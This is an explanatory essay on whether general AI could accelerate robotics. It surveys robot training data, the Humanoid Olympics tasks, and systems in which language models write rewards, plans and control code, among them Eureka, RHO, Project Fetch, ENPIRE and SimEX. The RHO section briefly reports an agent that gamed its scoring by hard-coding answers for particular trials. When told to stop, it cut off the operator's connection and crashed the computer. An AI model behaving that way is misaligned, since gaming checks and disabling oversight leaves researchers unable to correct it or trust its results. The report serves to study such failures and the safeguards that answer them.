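Teleoperation is the most direct method, but it is expensive because each hour of recordings takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. According to Malik's *Startups to Join*, Google DeepMind's RT-1 (2022) was an early network that treated robot control as predicting a sequence, much as a language model predicts text. Companies have since trained much larger models on such recordings. But operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they tend to move slowly.

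Generalist collects training data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes its "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and camera images while a person does ordinary manual work. The wearer presumably feels some resistance through the pincers, so the recorded movements reflect a person's sense of force even if the device does not measure force.

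Generalist then adapts the trained model to a particular robot and task with about one hour of robot data. Its April 2026 model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time at packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. On the same tasks, the previous model averaged 64%, and a model trained only on the task data averaged 19%. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems. Generalist ran these tests itself, on fairly simple tasks, and says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on other tasks.

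Generalist also claims that "robotics is no longer limited by data". Its own results suggest otherwise. It finds that the error a model makes in predicting the next movement falls with the amount of pretraining data D according to a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times as much data, and if it were 0.1, about a thousand times as much. More data always reduces the error, but each further improvement takes more data than the last. A smaller prediction error does not translate directly into a higher success rate, although in Generalist's robot tests more pretraining did raise success rates.

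Video of people at work is even cheaper to collect. In 2025 Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up, and Figure announced that it would train its humanoids on everyday first-person video. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models' ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerged as the models grew. But Figure also uses touch. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes the company's announcement of Helix 02, a system for controlling a whole humanoid, in which tactile sensing and palm cameras support finer hand movements. This slightly supports Brooks's argument.

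Robots at work also provide training data, though few general-purpose robots are in use yet. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays a claim by Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine that the company's model ran a laundry robot without help 92% of the time. Robots can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, which Physical Intelligence has used to raise success rates and speed.

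Learned world models would replace some of the practice. Such a model predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement, so a policy can train on its predictions. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that Ctrl-World, built by the Chinese company Star Motion Era with a Stanford group, ranked first on a leaderboard for such models. But world models also learn from recordings, and one trained on camera images doesn't predict the forces on a fingertip.

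### The Humanoid Olympics

The best evidence against Brooks comes from a list of household tasks that Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, posted in September 2025 as *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Brooks's essay cites the list as a sign of how far robots still had to go. It has fifteen tasks in five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. A general-purpose robot had to do each task by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, within ten times Holson's own time.

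He chose tasks that he thought would defeat the existing methods. Operators had no good way to feel forces at the robot's wrist, could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and had no sense of touch. He guessed from videos that robots were accurate to one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to put a key in a lock. He expected the hardest tasks to be solved in a year to a year and a half, except for hanging up a dress shirt, which he expected to take three to ten years.

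IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, for a robot that opened a door with a round knob and went through in 18 seconds. In December Physical Intelligence published videos of ten tasks done within the rules. Its robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. They also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives a count of eleven, which evidently includes the orange. The company had collected under nine hours of data for most tasks. Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up matched socks.

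Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that handling keys and socks needed a many-fingered hand. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, because the robots had managed with cameras and pincers. He explained to Scientific American that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, lets a robot judge force by seeing the rubber of its grip bend and the knife press into the bread. The robot has no touch sensors, but the images give it some of the information that touch would.

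However, a medal requires only one successful video. The company's policies succeeded 52% of the time on average, though it calls this a side project and says it did not try everything to make them reliable. Holson warns that a different table, sock or lighting might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times more data. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away; he used to say fifteen. In 2026, after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us" into assuming it has a person's general competence.

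When Holson set a second round, a few of the original medals were still unclaimed, including those for hanging the shirt, peeling the orange without a tool, and turning a key in a lock without using the other hand. Star Motion Era claims it has since peeled the orange by hand, according to Machine Heart's summary.

The new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* require more speed, strength and control within the hand. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, throwing a yo-yo, sorting a hand of cards and putting on a duvet cover. Several leave no time to pause, so a robot can't make up for a crude grip by moving slowly and carefully. At a separate competition in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

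### What a general AI would change

The number of examples a robot needs for each new task is falling. By November 2026 Generalist claimed that its newest model could learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. Better algorithms contributed to the past year's gains, and an AI that matched top researchers could presumably find more of them. But the models were also trained on far more recorded practice. To test how much this matters, Physical Intelligence adapted a standard vision-language model to the Olympic tasks without the company's robot pretraining. This model failed every task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's robot model.

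That test does not settle what a general AI could do, since a standard vision-language model is much weaker and cannot experiment. But it is evidence against assuming that general knowledge quickly turns into physical skill. A person who learns to operate an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon draws on decades of experience with their own hands. Jang argued in 2024 that general AI and general-purpose robots should arrive at roughly the same time, because the two fields face the same engineering problems. The main difference between the fields is data, and Jang says little about where robotics will get it.

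Much of the data could be bought. Goldberg's 100,000 years comes to 877 million hours. If recordings from wearable devices count, about 440,000 people working full time could make them in a year, for roughly $17.5 billion in wages at $20 an hour, plus the cost of the devices. If only teleoperation counts, the work also takes about 146,000 robots running three shifts a day. A reader of Brooks's essay guessed it would take trillions of dollars and a hundred years. The AI could also reduce the number of hours needed by working out what to record, which is a research problem. Generalist finds that the quality and variety of recordings matter more than their quantity.

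There is less evidence that better simulators can replace handling real objects, where the sim-to-real gap is hardest to close. Goldberg explains that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and friction depends on microscopic differences between surfaces. A general AI could write a faster and more detailed simulator, but somebody would still have to measure the surfaces. AI agents that run their own robot experiments can do without demonstrations for some tasks, but they still need time on real machines.

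The evidence is clearest for using other sensors in place of touch, because wrist cameras did what Holson thought only force sensors could do. Cameras fail where the robot cannot see the contact, as with Brooks's bag pocket or the connector behind a flange in Binder's audit. New touch sensors may eventually cover those cases. But if nothing in the old recordings depends on what the fingers felt, an AI could not recover it from them. If touch proves essential, companies would have to build devices that record it and have people collect the data again. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, replacing its half a million hours would take about a year.

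## Language models that write rewards, plans and control code: from Eureka to Project Fetch

Robot recordings are scarce, but language models have learned from billions of lines of computer code. Since 2022, researchers have used these models to write robot software. Roboticists spend much of their time writing, testing and tuning software, so this work gives the researcher argument its longest track record so far.

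### Plans and programs in 2022

Later work builds on two early systems from Google. The first, SayCan, used a language model only as a planner. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot that engineers had already trained in short skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each request, the language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step, and another network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, ran the skill with the highest product and repeated. In a mock kitchen, it planned 84% of 101 requests correctly and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%. When the engineers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the drawer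 skills often failed.

The second system, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), had the model write a short program instead of choosing from a list of skills. To move a drinks can a bit to the right, a SayCan-style planner needs a skill trained for that. Here, the model wrote a program that moves the gripper to the can, closes it, reads its position, moves it 10 centimetres to the right and lets go. The program could include loops and conditions, so the robot could keep moving until its camera detected an apple. New requests like these required no extra data or training. But people had supplied the functions for finding an object and moving the gripper, and the model mostly combined them.

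### Eureka: searching for a reward

Nobody can write out the finger movements for spinning a pen, so programming a robot directly would not have produced that skill. For skills like this, engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. In Eureka, GPT-4 does the trial and error.

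Let M be the simulated world, R a reward function, and A_M(R) the policy that reinforcement learning produces when it trains in M on R. A fitness function, F, scores the finished policy on the job itself. The problem is to find the R that maximises

F(A_M(R))

Training directly on F often fails because F gives too little information. In the cabinet-opening task, F is 1 if the door has opened past a set point and 0 otherwise. A policy that starts with random movements scores 0 almost every time and has nothing to learn from. A good R gives partial credit for progress, such as moving the hand closer to the handle.

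Eureka works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in English and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe and control.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one in simulation, and F scores the results.
4. The system picks the best reward and lists how each of its terms changed during training.
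5. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised versions of the best reward.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, testing as many as 400 reward functions, each with its own training run. This was feasible because the simulator runs on graphics chips, which makes training up to a thousand times faster.

One of their examples is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand until it reaches a target orientation. Simplified, the first draft was

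R = exp(−20d) + m

where d measures how far the object is from the target orientation and m is its distance from the nearest fingertip. The second term has the wrong sign. It gives the hand more points for keeping its fingers away from the object. A later version was

R = 0.5 exp(−30d) + 0.3 exp(−10m) − 0.2p

Now the distance term is largest when a fingertip touches the object, and the orientation term rises more steeply near the target. The new term p penalizes spinning the object too fast, but the penalty starts at 1 when the spin passes a threshold and shrinks towards zero as the spin gets faster, so a very fast spin is barely penalized. A human reviewer would probably call that a bug. Not every term has to make sense, because Eureka keeps whichever reward produces the policy with the best fitness score.

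Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with human experts, who had designed the tasks, on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 83% overall. According to the abstract, it outperformed them on 83% of the tasks, but that figure evidently includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale adjusted for differences between tasks.

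GPT-4's first-round rewards were worse on average than the experts', but it overtook them by revising. Writing 32 rewards in one go did worse than writing two rounds of 16, so the feedback mattered. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score and not the history of each reward term, the average score on the first set of tasks fell by 28.6%. The result is therefore mainly evidence that persistent automated search beats the amount of tuning that experts normally do. The experts did have an advantage, because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards.

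On a selection of tasks, starting the search with a human-written reward gave the best results. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter, such as the distance to the handle, but worse at combining them into a formula.

Eureka also produced a policy that spun a pen in a simulated five-fingered hand, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had done before. People planned the training in two stages: the hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised the sequence that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from the start never completed a turn.

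### DrEureka: from the simulator to a robot dog

Every Eureka result above comes from simulation. When the same group ran a policy trained with plain Eureka on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, the robot did not walk at all. A policy can score well in simulation by straining the motors or moving in ways that a real machine cannot.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, therefore changed the problem. The policy still trains in the simulated world M, but its fitness counts in the real world, M*. The designer now chooses both the reward R and the randomisation T, the ranges within which the simulator varies friction, weight and so on. The aim is to maximise

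F_M*(A(M, T, R))

DrEureka first asks GPT-4 for a reward with terms for safety and smooth movement. It then tests the resulting policy in simulation, changing one physical quantity at a time to find the range over which the robot still walks. GPT-4 reads those ranges and chooses which quantities to vary and by how much. For bounciness it chose the lower half of the range, explaining that the task did not involve bouncing. It produced 16 such configurations, and the researchers trained policies on all of them and tried them on the real robot. The target speed was 2 metres per second:

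| Reward and randomisation | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Both designed by people | 1.32 |
| Plain Eureka, no randomisation | 0.0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, people's randomisation | 1.35 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's randomisation without the tested ranges | 0.09 |

GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was almost useless without simulated tests. When it had no tested ranges to work from, 15 of its 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many tripped the robot's power protection. With tested ranges, GPT-4 did better than the human design. But the human-designed policy had trained for a range of speeds and DrEureka's for only one, and Ma and colleagues say the ranking matters less than the fact that the method works. The best configuration's result also makes the method look better than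 it is, because simulation could not show which of the 16 would perform best. The researchers had to run them on a five-metre track to find out.

The same method trained a robot hand to rotate a cube without seeing it. In 20 seconds, the method's best policy turned the cube almost three times as far as the human-designed policy did. The method's average policy turned it somewhat further than the human-designed one but dropped it sooner.

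The group also had the robot dog walk on a yoga ball, a new task with no earlier design to copy. The simulator could not model a soft, bouncing ball. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes. That is a good result for software that GPT-4 designed without seeing a real robot, and it is evidence that randomisation can make up for a poor simulator, at least in balancing.

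### Control code in 2026: CaP-X, RHO and newer agents

Code as Policies left it unclear how much of its success came from the model and how much from the functions people had supplied. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. (Goldberg, who had called for combining trained networks with ordinary engineering, is one of the project's leaders.) At the easiest level, the models could call functions that did a whole step, such as grasping a named object. At the hardest, they had only basic tools, such as functions that outline an object in an image or calculate the joint angles for a given hand position.

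The average success rate fell each time the researchers removed some of this help. At the hardest level, no model writing a single program matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. The experts were seven of the co-authors, and unlike the models, they could test and debug their programs. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing AI, calls physical grounding the central bottleneck in this kind of robot control, because code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot moves continuously and its success depends on contact and calibration.

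Letting the models try again recovered much of the loss. Error messages and printed output helped nearly all of them, but camera images made the results worse, possibly because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. A separate model that described in words what had changed in the scene helped most. Fu and colleagues built these lessons into an agent, CaP-Agent0, which also generates several programs at once and has a library of nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. Using only the basic tools, it matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favours the agent because it could see the result and correct its program, while each human program ran only once.

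Practice at writing programs in simulation also raised a small language model's success on real arms, from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking one. Programs written by people succeeded 92% and 84% of the time. The model's success at lifting did not drop from simulation, where it was 80%. Its program calls the same functions in simulation and on the real arm, so only those functions have to handle real-world conditions. This avoids much of the sim-to-real gap, but only where somebody has already built functions that are reliable on real machines.

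CaP-Agent0 can call language models up to 66 times in one trial, which is too slow for many jobs. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model before the robot starts work. A coding agent edits a whole folder of control software, runs it in the simulator, reads the errors and revises it. The search keeps versions that do best on at least some trials, even if their average is poor, because promising ideas often have poor averages at first. The finished software runs without a language model.

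On the seven CaP-X tasks, RHO scored 70.0%, against 68.29% for CaP-Agent0. That is 490 successes in 700 trials against 478, which could easily be chance. The scores on single tasks differ much more:

| Task | RHO | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stacking cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restacking cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg | 1 | 0 |
| Wiping a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lifting with two arms | 53 | 74 |
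| Handing over between arms | 86 | 20 |

Neither system can do the nut task, which needs precise contact. RHO's advantage is that it needs no second attempt, whereas CaP-Agent0's score drops to 24% when it gets only one program and no feedback. Finding the best RHO software cost $2,821 in model use, and that software still scores below the human experts' 88.5%.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tried RHO on a benchmark in which a language model directs the robot throughout the task. RHO rewrote the model's instructions and tools, and success rose from 23.5% to 44.3% with 27% fewer tool calls. On a third benchmark, which changes the positions of objects or the instructions, RHO's software succeeded 45.0% of the time. A leading vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, trained on the unchanged tasks, averaged 12.83%. All three benchmarks are simulated. The team expects its software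 to work on real robots after some adjustment but has not tested this.

In an early run of their search, an agent wrote fixed answers for particular trials instead of a general program. When the researchers told it to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and crashed the computer. They then separated the agent from the scoring system, because a search for high scores will also find ways to cheat.

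The models have improved since then. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer coding agents access to a simulator and $20 of model use per program. Each program had to work for any arrangement of the objects. Across 16 simulated environments, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time, those by Anthropic's Opus 5 82%, and those by GPT-5.6 Sol, on a lower effort setting, 56%. Planning software that people had engineered for the same tasks succeeded 47% of the time. Some programs used tricks that the researchers had not found in earlier work on these benchmarks, so the models are unlikely to have just repeated their training data.

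These programs received the exact position of every object, so they never had to interpret a camera image. They also did badly when many small things had to move at once. Even GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded only 3% of the time on a basic sweeping task and 14% on a three-dimensional scooping and pouring task. Those scores rose to 44% and 42% when the agent could read the simulator's source code, which specifies exactly how the simulated objects behave. Nobody has such an exact description of real materials like a pile of rice.

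### Project Fetch

Roboticists also spend time getting unfamiliar machines to respond at all. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them a roboticist, into two teams and gave each team a robot dog. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks in a day, and the other team completed six. Neither team got its dog to autonomously find a beach ball and bring it back.

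Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and the team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected, though, that team was quicker than the team with Claude to write a program for steering the dog and another for tracking its position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

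Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported on a second phase of *Project Fetch*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model go on to each new task. The model did this three times. On the four tasks in the second phase that both human teams had completed, the results were:

| Who did the work | Time | Lines of code, all tasks |
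|---|---|---|
| Four people | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team using Claude. By the formula for the speed limit on research, that is possible only if that team spent no more than about 5% of its time waiting for the robot, or if the model needed fewer attempts. Both are plausible, since much of the model's code worked the first time. The tasks were mostly reading documentation and writing software to receive data, which language models do best.

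Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and lined it up, but could not control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. People using a handheld controller had learned to do this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. A more experienced roboticist at Anthropic later wrote a program that fetched the ball. The failure is therefore evidence that Opus 4.7 was below expert level at this task, but weaker evidence about an AI that matches top researchers.

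The dog's own software handled walking, so the model only had to tell it where to go and how fast, not train a joint-level policy like DrEureka's. Anthropic separately tests whether Claude can train a controller for a four-legged robot, and reported in 2025 that its models could not yet do this by themselves, even in simulation. Ilie and colleagues write that more research is needed on whether models can produce such policies or design robots.

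The evidence is thin because a company tested its own product, with only eight people and three trials. The participants weren't roboticists, so their times don't show how Claude compares with an expert. They also used Claude every day at work, so those who had to do without it probably missed it more than most people would. But the improvement in under a year is large enough that these problems can hardly explain all of it. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling of the models, not to any effort to improve their robotics. If they are right, an AI can get better at a part of robotics without new robot data, as the researcher argument implies for software.

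### What people still supplied

In each of these projects, the model took over a different part of a roboticist's work:

| System | What the model did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Chose the next skill | The trained skills |
| Code as Policies | Wrote short control programs | Functions for seeing and moving |
| Eureka | Wrote and revised rewards | The simulator, the task description, the fitness function and the training method |
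| DrEureka | Wrote rewards and set the randomisation | The same, plus the tests on real robots |
| CaP-Agent0 | Wrote and corrected control programs | Basic functions for seeing and moving |
| RHO | Wrote the whole control software | Basic functions, scoring and safeguards against cheating |
| Project Fetch, second phase | Connected the robot and wrote software for its sensors | A robot that could already walk, and approval of commands |

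The model's share of the work has grown from choosing a skill to writing an entire program. Most of what people supplied, such as simulators and definitions of success, is desk work that an AI matching top researchers could presumably do too. But some of this help contained more insight than it seems to. In one Eureka task, a robot hand has to pass an object to another hand that it cannot reach. The description people gave GPT-4 explained that the object must be thrown, and working that out is part of the research.

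These systems applied known methods to one task at a time, over many attempts, rather than inventing a new way to train robots. That is useful because tuning takes up so much of a roboticist's time. But it is weaker evidence that an AI could overcome the shortage of training data or robots' lack of touch, where a known method may not be enough.

The searches also depend on trials that are quick and easy to run. If a task isn't simulated well enough for Eureka, and each policy needs a day of practice on a real robot, testing 400 rewards would keep one robot busy for more than a year. Eighty robots could test all 80 rewards in a round at once, but the five rounds have to run in sequence, so the search would take five days. A person or an automated system would also have to reset the robots, notice when one broke and decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Agents such as ENPIRE and SimEX,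 which run robot experiments themselves, try to automate this work too.

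## AI agents that run robot experiments: ENPIRE and SimEX

On a real robot, unlike in Eureka's simulator, someone also has to reset and judge every attempt. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents most of this work as well. The team is from the chip company NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley, and includes Goldberg.

Their robot has two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, a camera above the table and another on each wrist. They gave it four tasks:

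- Push-T: slide a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it
- Pin insertion: put pins into holes 4 millimetres wide
- GPU insertion: seat a graphics processor in a thin socket on a motherboard
- Zip-tie cutting: pick up scissors and cut the tail off a zip tie

### First the bench, then the research

In ENPIRE's first stage, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts at each task and specifies how accurately and quickly a program must distinguish success from failure. The agent then writes that program. The program for pins combines camera images, the height of the gripper and the force on it. The program for zip ties uses two cameras, because from one angle a strap can seem to pass through the head when it doesn't.

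The agent also writes a reset routine. This usually returns the robot to a point just before the hardest part of the task, such as holding the pin above its hole, so that the robot spends its time practising that part. People assess these programs, the agent revises them, and they then stay fixed.

In the second stage, the agent works without help, with instructions to succeed 50 times out of 50. It reads published research, edits the training code, trains a policy, runs it on the robot, studies the videos and logs, and tries again. It may write a script, train on demonstrations, use reinforcement learning or combine these methods.

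For pin insertion, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few produced most of the progress. The most notable, an established technique, added 10.8 percentage points by keeping the policy close to recorded demonstrations while reinforcement learning improved it. Changing how many examples the network processes at a time later added 0.9 points. As with Eureka, the gains came from a long automated search through known methods.

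### What the 99% counts

Xiao and colleagues report that their agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on tasks such as Push-T, the pins and the zip tie. The robot gets up to eight retries, and success on any of them counts. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time would also score 99% over eight of them. Xiao and colleagues reply that the tries are not independent, because the policy sees each failure and adjusts, and that real work requires this ability to recover. That is a fair reply for inserting a pin, where the robot can try again after a miss, but less so for cutting with scissors, where a wrong cut can't be undone.

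Xiao and colleagues compared agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three solved Push-T in simulation by writing and revising control rules. The first two reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi took twice as long. On the real table, two of the three failed because friction and the movement of the block varied between attempts. For the later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine written rules with trained networks.

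### Eight robots instead of one

ENPIRE also measured how much extra robots help. Each robot had its own agent, and the agents shared their code so that one could copy a method that had worked for another.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Speed-up | Limit with unlimited robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.3 | About 2.7 |

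The last column applies the formula for the speed limit on research, with k = 8 for the work that eight robots can share. The speed-up of 2.5 on Push-T implies that about 31% of the time went to work that extra robots could not shorten. These figures are rough because the times are rounded and luck affects any search.

Most of the remaining work was done on computers, and the robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. Each robot in the larger fleet was idle for a larger share of the time, because its agent also had to read what the other agents had done. A faster AI would shorten all of this idle time, so the result on these short tasks favours the researcher argument.

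Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. As the fleet grew, the total number of tokens needed to produce a successful policy rose much faster than the time needed fell.

The experiment added agents and robots together, so it cannot show what extra agents would achieve with the same number of robots.

### SimEX: practice in a rough simulator

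ENPIRE needs hours on real robots and a reliable way to reset every task. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the experiments into a simulator that the agent builds itself. The agent assembles a rough copy of the scene from a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects and a library of 3D shapes.

It then practises on tasks it invents, changing the weight, friction or position of objects and writing its own test of success for each task. It picks one weakness from its failures, sets itself about ten tasks that expose that weakness, and improves its code until it does better on them. It also repeats some tasks it has already solved, to check that the new code hasn't broken an old skill. Four copies of the agent do this in parallel for 20 rounds each. They can read about one another's experiments but cannot copy code.

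This practice produces a toolbox of code for seeing and moving, along with a guide to its limits and known failures. When someone requests a task, a language model takes about 30 seconds to write a program that uses the toolbox.

Only then does the real robot move. Each real trial leads to a round of corrections:

1. The robot runs the program once.
2. The simulator replays the same program, and the agent corrects the simulator until it reproduces what happened on the table.
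3. The agent proposes several explanations for what went wrong and writes a different repair for each.
4. It tries the repairs in the corrected simulator and chooses one, or keeps the old code, for the next real trial.

After five such trials, which took about 10 minutes of robot time per task, Hu and colleagues froze the toolbox and tested it. The robot put four plates into a box in 10 out of 10 attempts, folded a towel in half in 8 out of 10, and scanned the barcodes of two objects and put them away in 8 out of 10. It succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts overall, compared with 3 for the best competing method.

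The best competitor was Hu and colleagues' own version of ENPIRE, limited to the same five trials. The original runs for hours with automatic resets, so the comparison shows how much each method learns from a few minutes on a robot. The 10% success rate is not an estimate of how often the original ENPIRE succeeds.

### What the simulator adds

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of SimEX to see which ones mattered. This took thousands of attempts, so they used a second, independently built simulator in place of the real robot. The table gives average success rates in per cent over seven tasks of each kind:

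| Method | Plates | Towels | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimEX | 94 | 67 | 85 |
| No simulator between trials | 79 | 39 | 58 |
| Practice on a fixed goal, without invented tasks | 60 | 47 | 24 |
| Simulated practice only | 27 | 36 | 1 |
| Trials on the target robot only (the ENPIRE version) | 35 | 34 | 0 |

On the barcode tasks, simulated practice alone and real trials alone were both almost useless, but the combination succeeded 85% of the time. Simulated practice gave the agent skills that needed only one or two corrections to work, and the real trials showed which corrections to make. The simulator did not have to be accurate. The one for towels was crude, but results were also weakest on the towel tasks, where even the full system folded a rotated towel in half in only 8 of 25 attempts.

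On the barcode tasks, each copy of the agent spent an average of 5.4 hours thinking during practice and another 31 minutes thinking during the corrections. The ten minutes of robot time made up about 3% of the total, leaving out the simulator's running time and the work of the person who reset the scene between trials. An AI that thought ten times faster would therefore finish about eight times sooner, a bigger speedup than adding robots, as ENPIRE did, could have achieved.

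SimEX also did better with a stronger model. With the same robot interface and number of trials, it succeeded on 67% of the barcode attempts using GPT-5.5 and 82% using GPT-6 Astra. This is some of the most direct evidence that a stronger general model produces better robot skills without new robot recordings, although the test was simulated.

### Two hands with many fingers

ENPIRE and SimEX use grippers that can only open and close. In *PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-6 Astra write programs for pairs of many-fingered hands, for which demonstrations are especially scarce. Eight agents explore a task in parallel in simulation and share what they find. Each can return to a saved moment to retry a difficult step.

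Another agent then makes the best program more reliable. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 33% of the time. The agent therefore measures each step's success rate over many random arrangements of the objects and repairs the least reliable step first. The finished program runs without a language model.

On Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark with 26 two-handed tasks, the repairs raised the success rate from 44.6% to 60.6%. The best trained policy, which had learned from human demonstrations, succeeded 58.6% of the time. On a second benchmark, DexJoCo, with the objects, cameras and lighting all varied, the programs succeeded 81.0% of the time and the best trained policy 40.3%. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a coding agent mastered a range of robot tasks without demonstrations once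 it could explore more.

The programs did best on tasks that depend on position and timing, such as playing a piano melody (99.5%, against 32.0% for the best trained policy). They did worst on tasks where the hand must control force continuously, and almost never managed to place a frying pan on its stand, or to pour from a bottle in one hand into a glass in the other and put the bottle back. These results partly support Brooks's view of touch. The programs do receive fingertip readings, but the simulated sensors are so coarse that the programs mostly detect contact from the fingers lagging behind their commands.

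Ruan and colleagues also ran programs on two real arms with 22-jointed hands. The hands stacked cubes, wrote "Dex" with a brush and played the piano, and a new piece usually took between 30 minutes and an hour of further work. The team did not measure success over repeated trials on the real robot, so it is unclear how often the programs work there. In simulation, one piano program solved all 32 test arrangements, but it solved none after the team updated the simulator. Another round of repairs brought it back to 31.

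### An agent at the controls

These three systems mostly test the researcher argument, since the agent prepares a policy or program that then runs without it. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the operator argument. Its agent controls the arm throughout the task, with no training for that task or setting. It requests a camera image, writes a short program to calculate where the gripper should go, moves the arm, looks at the result and decides what to do next.

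With GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in 64 of 70 attempts overall, and in at least 80% of attempts on seven of eight task variants. It did worst at folding both ends of a towel at once, succeeding in 3 of 5 attempts. It built structures from a photograph, turned dice to show a requested number, and threw objects at a target. It also assembled parts after watching a video of a person doing so, and some of the parts had less than a millimetre of room on each side. When a tube fell over during one assembly, the agent changed the angle of its grip and tried again.

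This is much better than Isola's description of language models as robot operators suggests, but it is slow and expensive. Assembling four pairs of parts took 37 minutes on average and cost $16.62 in model use. In one assembly that took 48.6 minutes, the agent spent 68% of the time reasoning and the robot moved for 24%. Even with no reasoning time, the job would have taken over 15 minutes. Grouping several movements between decisions helped a lot. A faster version of the system built a six-block pyramid in 10 minutes for $4.19. That is still about the cost of 13 minutes of work at $20 an hour, and a person could stack the blocks in well under a minute.

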